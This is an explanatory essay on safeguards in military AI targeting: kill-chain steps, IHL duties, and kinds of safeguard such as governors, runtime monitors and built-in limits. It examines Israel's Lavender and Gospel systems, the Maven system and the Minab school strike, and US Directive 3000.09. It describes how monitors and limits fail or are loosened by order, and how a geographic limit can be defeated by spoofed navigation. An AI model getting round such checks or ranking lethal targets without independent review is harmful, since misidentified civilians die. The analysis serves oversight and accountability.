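# Safety constraints in military AI: what is used in war, what is proposed and what states are negotiating

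## What counts as a safeguard in military AI

Military AI is machine-learning and related software that armed forces use for tasks ranging from scheduling repairs to guiding missiles. Its most contested use is targeting, which means choosing whom or what to attack and carrying out the attack. Armed forces have used AI for this in Gaza, Iran and Ukraine, among other wars, and lawyers, engineers, companies and governments have proposed many ways to keep it from killing the wrong people. A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent, stop or reveal a harmful act by a military AI system. It can be software, a procedure for staff or a legal rule. These serve very different purposes, so a dispute over whether an army "has safeguards" cannot be settled if each side means a different kind.

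### The steps of an attack

Suppose an army wants to destroy a mobile rocket launcher that fires from the edge of a town. It has to detect the launcher, identify it, rank it against other targets, approve an attack, strike, and assess the result. Military doctrine divides this sequence in various ways. In 1996 the US Air Force's chief of staff, General Ronald Fogleman, predicted that it would become possible to find, fix or track, and target anything moving on the earth's surface. The slogan later grew to include "engage" and "assess", as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) recounts. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun condense several published doctrines into four phases and note that these overlap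 and loop back in practice.

AI can be used at every step. Software is most obviously useful for detection, because drones, satellites, radars and telephone intercepts produce far more material than analysts can look through. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes MetaConstellation, a product of the data company Palantir that merges such feeds and tracks vehicles and structures in the images. Palantir says it also alerts an operator when the data meet a condition the operator has set.

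Identification comes next. An image model labels the vehicle as a launcher or a lorry. Identifying people takes more inference. Software may mark a man as a possible target because his movements and habits correlate with those of others already under suspicion, but this similarity is not evidence that he has done anything. Ranking then determines which of several hundred candidates the staff look at first and which they may never look at.

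At least on paper, a person approves the strike, but AI influences that decision through the target label, priority ranking, suggested munition and estimate of civilian deaths shown on the screen. A pilot, a missile that someone has aimed, or a weapon that selects the target itself may then carry out the strike. Afterwards, software can compare images from before and after, and its assessment informs the decision whether to attack again.

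Mistakes early in this chain carry through to the later steps. If the image model mistakes a water tanker for a launcher, the ranking software ranks it as a launcher, the munition software picks a warhead for a launcher, and the officer approves an attack on a launcher. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body with a mandate under the Geneva Conventions, warned of this effect in its April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*. When several systems feed one decision, the ICRC wrote, an error in one can compound or cascade through the whole process.

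### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Most of the software in that account is decision support, which analyses data and suggests targets or courses of action, while people decide whether to attack. Armies have had such systems since the 1970s, when they ran on hand-built decision trees; newer ones learn patterns from data. An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks a target without human intervention.

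The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) treats this definition as the standard one, and the wording that government experts agreed in Geneva in 2026 for lethal systems is similar. The definition does not require AI, so it covers missiles that home on enemy radars and, on some readings, landmines. The paper criticises it as so broad that it might also cover a chatbot that picks out people online and sends them propaganda. A definition can also be too narrow. Britain's defence ministry once reserved the term for machines "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which let it say that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no plans to develop any. It has since dropped that wording.

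The choice of safeguards depends mostly on how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter attacks the civilian unless something stops it, but when a decision-support system makes the same mistake, a person still has to believe the output and act on it. Blanchard and Bruun accordingly find that work on autonomous weapons has concentrated on limits set before launch and ways for an operator to intervene, such as a kill switch, whereas safeguards for decision support need to protect the user's ability to challenge, correct or ignore what the software proposes. Users can gradually lose that ability. Someone who attacks solely because the system recommended it has become what the ICRC calls a "human rubber stamp", and the system then works much like an autonomous weapon, even though a person is still involved.

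The same machine can also fall into either category, depending on a setting. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to fire at a target the system has found, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system fires by itself. The radar, launcher and missile are the same in both. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that policy should look at configuration, rules of engagement and command arrangements as well as at the equipment. This seems right, but it means that an outsider trying to verify a safeguard cannot tell from inspecting the product which mode a crew used at a given time.

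### What the law asks of an attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of war, places three duties on those who plan and carry out attacks.

Distinction means directing attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A crew may fire at a rocket launcher but not at a bakery van parked beside it. An attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one.

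Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated" (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012, *Proportionality in Attack*). Bombing a launcher that is out of ammunition and stands against the wall of a crowded shelter would very likely break this rule.

Precautions are the steps an attacker must take to spare civilians. The attacker must verify the target, choose weapons and timing with care, and warn people where circumstances permit. A commander who can wait an hour for the market next to a targeted launcher to close, without losing any military advantage, should wait. Even after the order is given, the attacker must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

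This last requirement is hard to meet with weapons that act alone. The user of an autonomous weapon judges distinction and proportionality before switching it on. Blanchard and Bruun note the concern that this judgement may go out of date while the weapon is still searching for a target, if the flight is long or people are moving about in the area. A person or a system therefore has to notice when circumstances change and be able to act on it.

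The main treaty text for these duties is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977. According to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified it by June 2025, but the United States and Iran had signed without ratifying and Israel had not signed. These three states are still bound by the duties under customary law. In the ICRC's study of customary law, Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck find that state practice has made proportionality binding in both wars between states and civil wars, and they also list distinction and precautions as customary rules.

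All these duties fall on people. The ICRC says that the humans using a system must comply with the law, and that the system itself cannot. A technical safeguard can help a commander meet a legal duty or make a breach harder, but it cannot meet the duty for the commander.

### Where a safeguard can sit

A measure against harm can be part of the model's trained behaviour, a fixed technical limit, a separate observer, or a rule for the people who use the system.

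Trained behaviour is what the developer has taught the model to do or refuse. A language model might decline to help plan an attack on a hospital because its training rewarded such refusals. Blanchard and Bruun mention an American start-up that advertised a chatbot for choosing munitions and said it had trained the chatbot on material that included military doctrine and IHL. Such training makes a model more likely to respond as intended but doesn't guarantee that it will, and anyone who can retrain the model can remove the behaviour.

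A fixed technical limit, or built-in limit, does not depend on what the model has learned. The ICRC wants binding international rules that would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature and cap each weapon's operating time, area of operation and number of attacks. Where nobody can supervise the weapon and switch it off, the ICRC asks for a mechanism that destroys or disables it once it has served its purpose. Limits like these are crude, which is part of their appeal, because a twenty-minute timer works whether or not the system can recognise a civilian.

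The third possibility is a component separate from the AI that monitors it and can block, pause, flag or record its actions. This can be called an "observer constraint", though the term is not settled, and researchers write about governors, runtime monitors and enforcers. A governor, such as the "ethical governor" that the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed for armed robots, checks a planned attack against a set of rules before the weapon may fire. In computer science, a runtime monitor compares a program's behaviour with a written specification while the program runs, and an enforcer can also suppress or alter a forbidden action. Because these terms overlap, it helps to distinguish observers by what they can do. A blocking observer can stop an action before it happens, while a recording observer keeps evidence of what the system and its users did, which may deter misconduct or expose it later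 but cannot stop a strike in progress. A kill switch is neither, because it only carries out a decision that a person has already made.

Rules for people are the oldest and most common kind of safeguard. They include human approval (a person must authorise each attack the machine proposes), training, double-checking of intelligence, and the weapons review, a legal check that states make before they use a new weapon or method of war. How far reviews must cover decision-support software is disputed. Blanchard and Bruun consider the obligation clear for autonomous weapons but less so for support software, while the ICRC holds that states must review such software wherever it forms part of a weapon or of the process for using one. A review can also become outdated when a system's use changes. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) argue that such a change should trigger a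 new review, citing Maven, a US system that began as a video analysis tool and became a targeting tool after its operators experimented with it.

Most armies will combine several of these measures, and which ones they combine matters more than how many. An approval rule and a cap on the number of attacks fail for different reasons, so one can still work when the other fails. A second approval stage may add very little protection if both officers read the same screen.

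### Five questions to ask of any safeguard

1. What does it constrain?
2. How does it do so?
3. Who can remove it?
4. Does it depend on the same data as the system it checks?
5. What public evidence shows that it works?

An imaginary drone that hunts for rocket launchers on its own might have a geographic limit to keep it out of a town. The drone compares its position with a stored boundary and does not arm its warhead outside it. This limit constrains where the drone may attack but not what it attacks, so the drone could still strike a water tanker inside the permitted area if it mistakes it for a launcher. Removing the limit may require a signed software update from a factory engineer, or an operator may be able to redraw the boundary on a tablet. An army that says only that its drones "have geographic limits" has not disclosed how easily those limits can be removed. The drone probably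 gets its position from satellite navigation, which it also uses to steer. An enemy who fakes that signal can therefore send the drone into the town without the steering system or the limit detecting an error.

The fourth question is the easiest to overlook. A checker that has its own code but relies on the same information as the system it checks will catch some faults, such as an attack outside permitted hours. But if both look up the target in the same database, the checker will miss a wrong entry there.

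There is little public evidence because militaries classify much of how their systems work, and Wood and colleagues say they had to rely in places on educated guesses. One of their examples is Titan, a truck-mounted Palantir system. The US Army has received two, but little is known about the system except that it uses AI and supports targeting. When manufacturers do publish figures, these tend not to show how reliable a system is. Publicity for the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile, advertises an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 image frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that this equals a little over nine hours of footage at the speed of cinema film. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since well-chosen stills can teach an algorithm more than consecutive film frames. Even so, the number of training images doesn't show how often the missile would lock on to the wrong vehicle.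 To judge that, readers would need an error rate from tests run in realistic conditions by someone other than the seller.

### Three meanings of "absence"

Critics often say that safeguards are absent from military AI, but "absent" can mean three different things: that no safeguard exists, that none is public, or that none is independent of the system it is supposed to check.

Outsiders can almost never establish that an army has no safeguards, because the proof would lie in classified software and orders. They can much more easily show that an army has no public safeguards, since a thorough search is enough, but the search would also find nothing if the army had good safeguards and kept them secret. An army can also have many rules but no independent safeguard. It may require an officer to approve every strike, and may well publish that rule, but if the officer sees only what the targeting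 software displays, the check is not independent of the software.

Published criticism does not always distinguish between these. Assaad and Dorsey write that safeguards for proportionality and for estimating civilian harm are "rarely built into system architectures", and add that building them in may not be technically possible. "Rarely" is a claim about what exists, but their article gives no count of systems to support it, and a count would be hard to make because so much of the design work is secret. An outsider can support only the weaker claim that developers have rarely shown such safeguards in public. The Asser Institute's *Experts urge immediate safeguards on military use of AI Decision-Support systems* (2025) presents an appeal by legal scholars who make a different point, that decision support remains largely unregulated. They may well be right, but a system that no treaty regulates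 can still have limits that its owner installed and can remove without telling anyone.

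## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran: the safeguards that are known

The Israeli and US militaries both emphasise human approval as a safeguard in public. Israel has used decision-support systems in Gaza, and the United States has used one in Iran. Neither military is known to have published its rules for checking the targets the software proposes, or figures on how often its officers catch a bad one. Most of what outsiders know about the checking comes from soldiers and officials who spoke to journalists anonymously.

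### Lavender and the Gospel

About 48 hours into the war that followed Hamas's attack on Israel of 7 October 2023, Israel's chief of staff told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets in Gaza. When Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, the general answered that the army did not have that many approved targets. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, retells this exchange from the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth and argues that AI supplied the targets the army lacked. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014.

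Two systems proposed most of the targets. The Gospel marks buildings and other structures. Lavender marks people and scores them on statistical patterns in their phone calls, locations and social contacts, according to TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale getirdi*, a Turkish summary of Ben Daniel's analysis. A third system, "Where's Daddy?", tracks the digital signals of people already marked, as well as their children's phones, and sends an alert when the marked people enter their homes. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four of the Israeli military's digital tools and found that they use faulty data and inexact approximations.

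In December 2023, the Israeli military said that the Gospel helped it identify enemy combatants and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). The article also cited critics who called the system unproven at best. Far less is publicly known about how officers check the Gospel's suggestions than about how they check Lavender's.

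### The officers' account

Lavender became public in April 2024, when +972, a left-leaning Israeli magazine, and its sister publication Local Call published the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers (Abraham, 2024, *‘Lavender’*). All six had served in the war and worked first-hand with AI that generated targets. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that in the first weeks the army relied on it almost completely. Officers had general permission to adopt its lists without having to find out why the software had chosen a person or look at the raw intelligence.

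One officer said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, to make sure the person was male. At that rate, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five weeks of full-time work. This check would catch a woman whom the software had mistaken for a man, but not a male civilian who knew militants or whose phone had once belonged to one. The second mistake is more likely in a system that looks for patterns in calls and contacts.

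The officers also said that the army knew Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. TRT Haber's summary attributes this figure to an internal army check and converts it into some 3,700 people, which assumes that the rate held across the whole list. This is not a count of wrongful deaths, because the army didn't attack everyone on the list, and a strike on a correctly identified man could still kill his family. The officers told Abraham that the army usually struck the marked men at home at night, because they were easier to find there.

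According to TRT Haber's summary, army officers in the first weeks could accept 15 to 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior Hamas member and more than 100 in a strike on a senior commander. Thresholds like these would do more damage than Lavender's error rate. Even if Lavender had identified every target correctly, a rule allowing 15 civilian deaths for each junior member would still have permitted killing on an enormous scale.

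Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* relays officers' accounts to the Guardian that review was slower before 7 October, when several people would discuss an individual target and a legal adviser would sign it off. Afterwards, the officers said, their superiors shouted at them to bring more targets. One officer described his contribution as a "stamp of approval". Another, who had lost people in the attack, trusted the machine more than colleagues who had also lost people, because it "did it coldly". This is a serious point in favour of such software, since grieving and angry people make bad targeting decisions too, but it is weaker here because nobody carefully checked the machine's output.

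On this account, the army loosened the safeguard by order, without needing to change any code, and no outsider could have seen it happen.

### The Israeli military's account

The military immediately denied all this. In a statement the Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it said Lavender was "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" (quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?*, 2024). It also said that it did not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives, The Washington Times (2024) reported. A few days later, military spokesman Nadav Shoshani publicly defended Lavender, according to UPI (2024).

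This seems inconsistent with the military's statement four months earlier that the Gospel helped to identify enemy combatants. The military may have meant that software never makes the identification alone. "A database that cross-references intelligence on operatives" and "a system that scores people as likely operatives" could easily describe the same program.

The Israeli military gave a fuller account in October 2026, after the release of *NAZA*, a Guardian documentary named after the army's abbreviation for the civilians it expects a strike to kill. Anadolu's *İsrail'in Gazze'de sivilleri toplu halde bombalayan gizli bir sistem kullandığı belirtildi* reports that Abraham directed the film with Rachel Szor. It features 24 anonymous military and intelligence staff. According to the military's rebuttal, reported in JNS's *IDF rejects ‘NAZA’ claims of deliberate targeting of Gaza civilians*,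 authorised intelligence officers identify potential targets, other professionals plan the strikes, and operational commanders decide whether to attack. The military said that AI "has never independently selected targets". It denied having automatic thresholds, including the film's figures of 20 civilians for a junior fighter and 200 for a senior commander, and said that planners kept estimating civilian casualties after warning an area to evacuate.

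The army's statement about AI is consistent with the officers' accounts. If a person approves each name after 20 seconds, the army can truthfully say that its software never selected a target independently. However, its denial of fixed thresholds contradicts those accounts. Either one side is wrong, or the thresholds were a working habit that was never written down as a rule.

The military's best argument is that the witnesses were intelligence staff, who see only the early stages of targeting. It said the filmmakers left out the people who plan ways to reduce civilian harm, the legal advisers who review proposed strikes, and the commanders who reject some of them, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *NAZA used Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify*. An intelligence officer may well not know what a lawyer later did with a file. But a lawyer who receives a file on a man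 labelled a "Hamas operative" will probably ask whether the expected civilian harm is excessive for an attack on an operative. Whether the man is one is a question for the earlier stage, where the 20 seconds were spent. It is unclear from reports of the rebuttal whether anyone checked the identification a second time.

### Later testimony from Gaza

Both the 2024 investigation and the film are Abraham's work, and they may share some witnesses. Some independent support came in October 2026 from Yaniv Kubovich of the Israeli newspaper Haaretz. The Israeli veterans he interviewed also described much looser targeting rules after 7 October, as the progressive US news site Common Dreams relays in *IDF Vets*. One veteran said that the army brought untrained people, including reservists who had never served in intelligence, into its Targeting Directorate to look for minor targets, and that they marked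 anyone who displayed Hamas symbols on Facebook. If he is right, people rather than AI made some of the weakest identifications.

Kubovich's witnesses also described a strike in which the approval procedure seems to have worked as intended. On 31 October 2023 the air force wanted to kill a Hamas commander, Ibrahim Biari, who was in a tunnel somewhere under the Jabalia refugee camp. Because planners expected heavy civilian casualties, the decision went up to the chief of staff. The army calculated that the strike would kill or wound roughly 100 people. It got approval and brought down several occupied buildings. Hamas said that 400 people were killed or wounded, and one of the veterans said the army later realised that around 250 had died. In this account, the outcome did not depend on AI. Senior officers knew that heavy casualties were likely and accepted them, and more review time would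 not have changed the result unless the reviewers had applied a stricter standard.

Checks after a strike can also serve as a safeguard if the army learns from them. The military says it has reviewed hundreds of incidents, including cases of unintended civilian deaths. According to TRT Haber's summary of Ben Daniel's analysis, about 150 cases had been examined by August 2026, compared with tens of thousands of strikes, and no senior officer had been put on trial. The two figures may count different things. The same summary includes a more damaging allegation, that whenever the army killed someone Lavender had marked, it recorded that person as a "terrorist". If so, the army could not tell from its own records how often Lavender was wrong.

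The strongest claims go further than this evidence. *“Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system”* (2026), netzpolitik.org's interview with the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, presents an analysis that finds Lavender in violation of IHL. Ben Daniel argues that because the law is applied to one attack at a time, it is almost no help in judging the overall result when there are thousands of targets. He has a point about scale, but each attack must still be lawful, and a 20-second check is hard to reconcile with the duty to verify a target. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the defence think tank RUSI, is more cautious. The evidence suggests, according to the paper, that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but nobody can fully test the reported claims unless the military opens its systems, which it has not done.

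### The Maven Smart System in Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces relied heavily on the Maven Smart System, a Palantir product that grew out of a video analysis tool. Maven takes in more than 150 kinds of data, including satellite images, drone feeds, radar and intercepted signals. It then classifies targets, recommends weapons and assembles strike plans, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). The article also reports that Maven used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to rank targets by importance and draft a legal justification for each strike.

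The use of software to draft the legal case for a strike deserves more attention than it has had. Legal review protects civilians because the lawyer judges the target independently of the people who want to strike it. If the same software ranks the target and drafts the legal case, using the same classification of the site for both, the lawyer has to look for a reason to doubt that classification.

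In the first 24 hours of the Iran war, US forces hit more than 1,000 targets, or about one every 86 seconds. Staff had prepared the target list beforehand, so this rate doesn't show how long they spent reviewing each target. Officials told Bloomberg that Maven had cut the time needed to compile lists of proposed targets from hours to several minutes. After a month, the number of targets struck had reached 13,000, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

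Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters for the Middle East, said that AI helped his staff process information while people kept final authority over what to attack and when. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports his statement and notes that nothing published shows an AI system deciding on its own to attack. In the traditional process, a proposed target goes through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. Maven now comes between the first intelligence and the later reviews, so most of these people see a site after the software has processed it.

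### The school at Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the building and grounds of the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), on a site that had once been inside the base's perimeter. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited by Military Times, shows a wall appearing between the school and the base from 2013 to 2016. By 2018, a commercial satellite image showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. The school also had its own website.

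Counts of the dead in the Minab school strike vary. In March, Military Times reported at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials. In early April, the prosecutor in Minab announced a final toll of 156, which DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, breaks down as 120 pupils (73 boys and 47 girls), 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and the unborn child of one of the teachers. In June, the Associated Press' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) still gave more than 165. Bloomberg counts more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

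The most detailed account of the causes is a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times published in September as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It draws on unnamed officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry, who described small failures that added up.

The first was an old label that nobody had corrected. US intelligence had classified the site as an IRGC facility years earlier. Staff entered it into Maven under that label, along with many other sites, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. According to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, the New York Times found that targeting officials had used a seven-year-old satellite image that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial image from 2018, unless the officials' image was older than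 reported or nobody recognised the building as a school.

An analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main database used for targeting. Based on Bloomberg's account, it seems more likely that this warning never reached the people choosing targets than that they ignored it, although some press accounts, including O'Connor's, describe ignored warnings. If the officers never saw the warning, being more careful would not have helped.

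The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to finalise targets. Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with the contracts told Bloomberg that the government was primarily responsible for data quality.

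Former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and has no inside knowledge of the strike, told Military Times that the main problem was the school's closeness to a military site, not the AI. They are probably right that no algorithm mistook the school for a military building. Military Times cites Defense Department data showing that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, but that figure measures image recognition, and the error at Minab was already in the database. The software still mattered, because staff who believe that a program checks for stale data have less reason to check for themselves. Some Centcom staff believed this about a program whose maker says it was never meant to do so. Psychologists call the general tendency to rely too heavily on automated systems automation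 bias.

After the strike, Palantir built such a check. According to a person familiar with the work, Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for facts that would disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that people missed, and it has already caught some anomalies. This is the closest thing to an observer constraint that anyone has reported in the Iran war, although nothing public indicates that it can block a strike. A checker limited to the main database would have detected no inconsistency in the Minab entry, because the contrary evidence was in the analyst's separate log and in ordinary satellite pictures. It is unknown whether the new tool can read such sources.

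### The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams

The Pentagon had employed people whose work included this kind of checking. In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians because of a misidentification. The Biden administration then built up teams to prevent civilian harm. They mapped the civilian surroundings of a target, assessed who was likely to be present and developed less risky ways to strike. These reviews were not mandatory, but officials told Bloomberg they had become routine.

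Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of these teams. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that he cut the headcount across several of them by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 staff. Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one, and nobody on it reviewed the Minab site before the strike. The officials blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning and operations, so a fully staffed team might not have reviewed the site either.

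An impeachment resolution that Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, introduced in September accuses Hegseth of dismantling the same teams. The resolution, which DeCamp quotes, also says that Hegseth removed the most senior military lawyers, whose job was independent legal oversight, and tried to repeal civilian-protection requirements that Congress had imposed. These are accusations, and the resolution's drafters may have relied on the same press reports. Centcom says that it is working to improve civilian protection, and it held a symposium on the subject in October, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

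Bloomberg's sources were unsure whether the team's checks would have raised questions about the school site. There is some reason to think they would have, because mapping the civilian surroundings of a target means looking at what is there now, and the school was visible from space and on the internet. Of all the checks in the reported process, this mapping was the least likely to rely on the site's old classification.

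Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI which copies current practice can speed up that error. He also said that militaries rarely ask for civilian-protection features in AI tools and so don't get them. Palantir quickly added a data check after Minab, which suggests that the obstacle was seldom technical.

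### An inquiry without a published report

On 12 March, within two weeks of the strike, more than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon to ask whether Maven had helped identify the school as a target and whether a person had verified it. The Pentagon opened its full inquiry that month. In July CNN reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months. In October they said that Hegseth's advisers meant to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released the findings.

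The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump said on 14 July that he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what happened. The UN mission concluded in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report is not binding but could support later cases in international courts.

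Lawmakers have tried to make the Pentagon hand over its report. In June senators sought to block Hegseth's travel funds until he submitted it. The House's defence policy bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, and the Senate's draft has similar language. Under the House wording, the Pentagon could delay the deadline because it decides when the inquiry is complete.

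### The five questions applied

The table applies the five questions to the approval step, the one safeguard that both militaries describe. "Official" marks a statement by the military involved, and "Unnamed sources" marks press reports based on such sources. The official entries mostly establish that a step exists, while nearly all the information about how well people carried it out comes from unnamed sources.

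| Question | Lavender | The Gospel | Maven |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it constrain? | Official: whether a proposed strike goes ahead | Official: whether a proposed strike goes ahead | Official: what US forces attack, and when |
| How does it do so? | Official: planners and legal advisers review strikes, and a commander decides. Unnamed sources: in the first weeks, often a 20-second check | Official: planners and legal advisers review strikes, and a commander decides | Official: people make the final decision. Unnamed sources: several stages of review, most of them after Maven |
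| Who can remove it? | Unnamed sources: the army relaxed it by order | Unknown | Unnamed sources: the defense secretary cut the civilian-harm teams. Unknown: who could waive the other reviews |
| Does it depend on the same data? | Unnamed sources: largely, because officers did not have to open the raw intelligence | Unknown | Unnamed sources: at Minab, yes |
| What public evidence shows that it works? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

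## Human approval: the rules and the evidence

In 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. US policy requires less. The Pentagon's main rule on autonomy in weapons does not require a person to approve each attack, and it does not cover targeting software such as Maven. Experiments also give good reason to doubt that people who approve a machine's proposals catch most of its mistakes.

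### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012. The revised version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires developers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". It does not define "appropriate", and the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, noted that the 2012 version did not explain the phrase either. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles has seconds to fire, while a drone searching for vehicles may have an hour. No fixed amount of human involvement would suit both, which is a practical reason to keep the phrase vague, but the vagueness also makes the standard hard for any weapon to fail.

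A commander can exercise judgement over the use of force without approving each attack, for example by deciding to release a weapon over a certain valley for half an hour, where it may then pick its own targets. The directive permits this and sets out a procedure for approving such weapons. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), a two-part essay from the US National Defense University, therefore overstates the requirement when it says that the directive mandates human involvement in all engagements.

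The written procedure is demanding. Before formal development of an autonomous weapon begins, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. Before troops receive it, the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman must approve it. They must verify, among other things, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, that testers have tried it in realistic conditions, and that it will break off or ask an operator for input if it cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area. If engineers later change the algorithm or the intended targets substantially, the weapon needs a new review.

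Many weapons are exempt from these senior reviews. The exemptions cover weapons that attack only what an operator has selected, and supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles and other objects. The deputy secretary can also waive the reviews for any weapon in cases of "urgent military need". The reviews assess a type of weapon before anyone uses it. Once a weapon has passed, the directive leaves commanders, the law of war and the rules of engagement to determine who approves a given attack.

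### Why targeting software falls outside it

The directive excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". Software that recommends targets does not fire anything, so the exclusion covers it. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways call this a gap based on the flawed presumption that software which only shapes a decision leaves human judgement intact.

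The line produces odd results, because it can put two cases under different rules even when the people targeted run the same risk of mistaken identity. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes one that points out potential targets to its operator or ranks selected targets by priority. If a drone's own computer draws the operator's attention to a lorry, the directive's rules on testing and clear displays apply. If a separate program at headquarters puts the same lorry on a list, and an officer passes the coordinates to a missile crew, those rules cover at most the missile, not the program.

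Some rules do cover decision support. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted ethical principles for all its AI. They require that staff be able to understand and audit a system, and switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. Lawyers also still review strikes. But the principles do not specify an official who must approve a targeting program or a test it must pass. US officials told CNN in September 2026 that no single set of rules governs how staff must verify AI-generated information before using it in an operation.

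Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive to decision support. Under their proposal, a named person in the chain of command would be accountable for each attack that involves AI-generated targets, operators would carefully review each such target at every stage, and lawyers would have to review the software as a means or method of warfare. This would close the gap in the written rules, but whether operators could review targets carefully in practice would depend on how many each of them gets, which the proposal does not limit.

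### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy that ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first". The memo from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, changes the conditions in which people apply Directive 3000.09 and check what AI produces. It does not mention or amend the directive itself.

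Its best-known sentence is an instruction to staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" to act on this, with authority to waive any requirement not in a statute. A Pentagon directive is not a statute, so on its face this power could extend to the testing rules in 3000.09. But under that directive only the deputy secretary can waive its senior reviews, and it is unclear how the two powers fit together. In a speech, Hegseth described obstacles in several areas, including test and evaluation, as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

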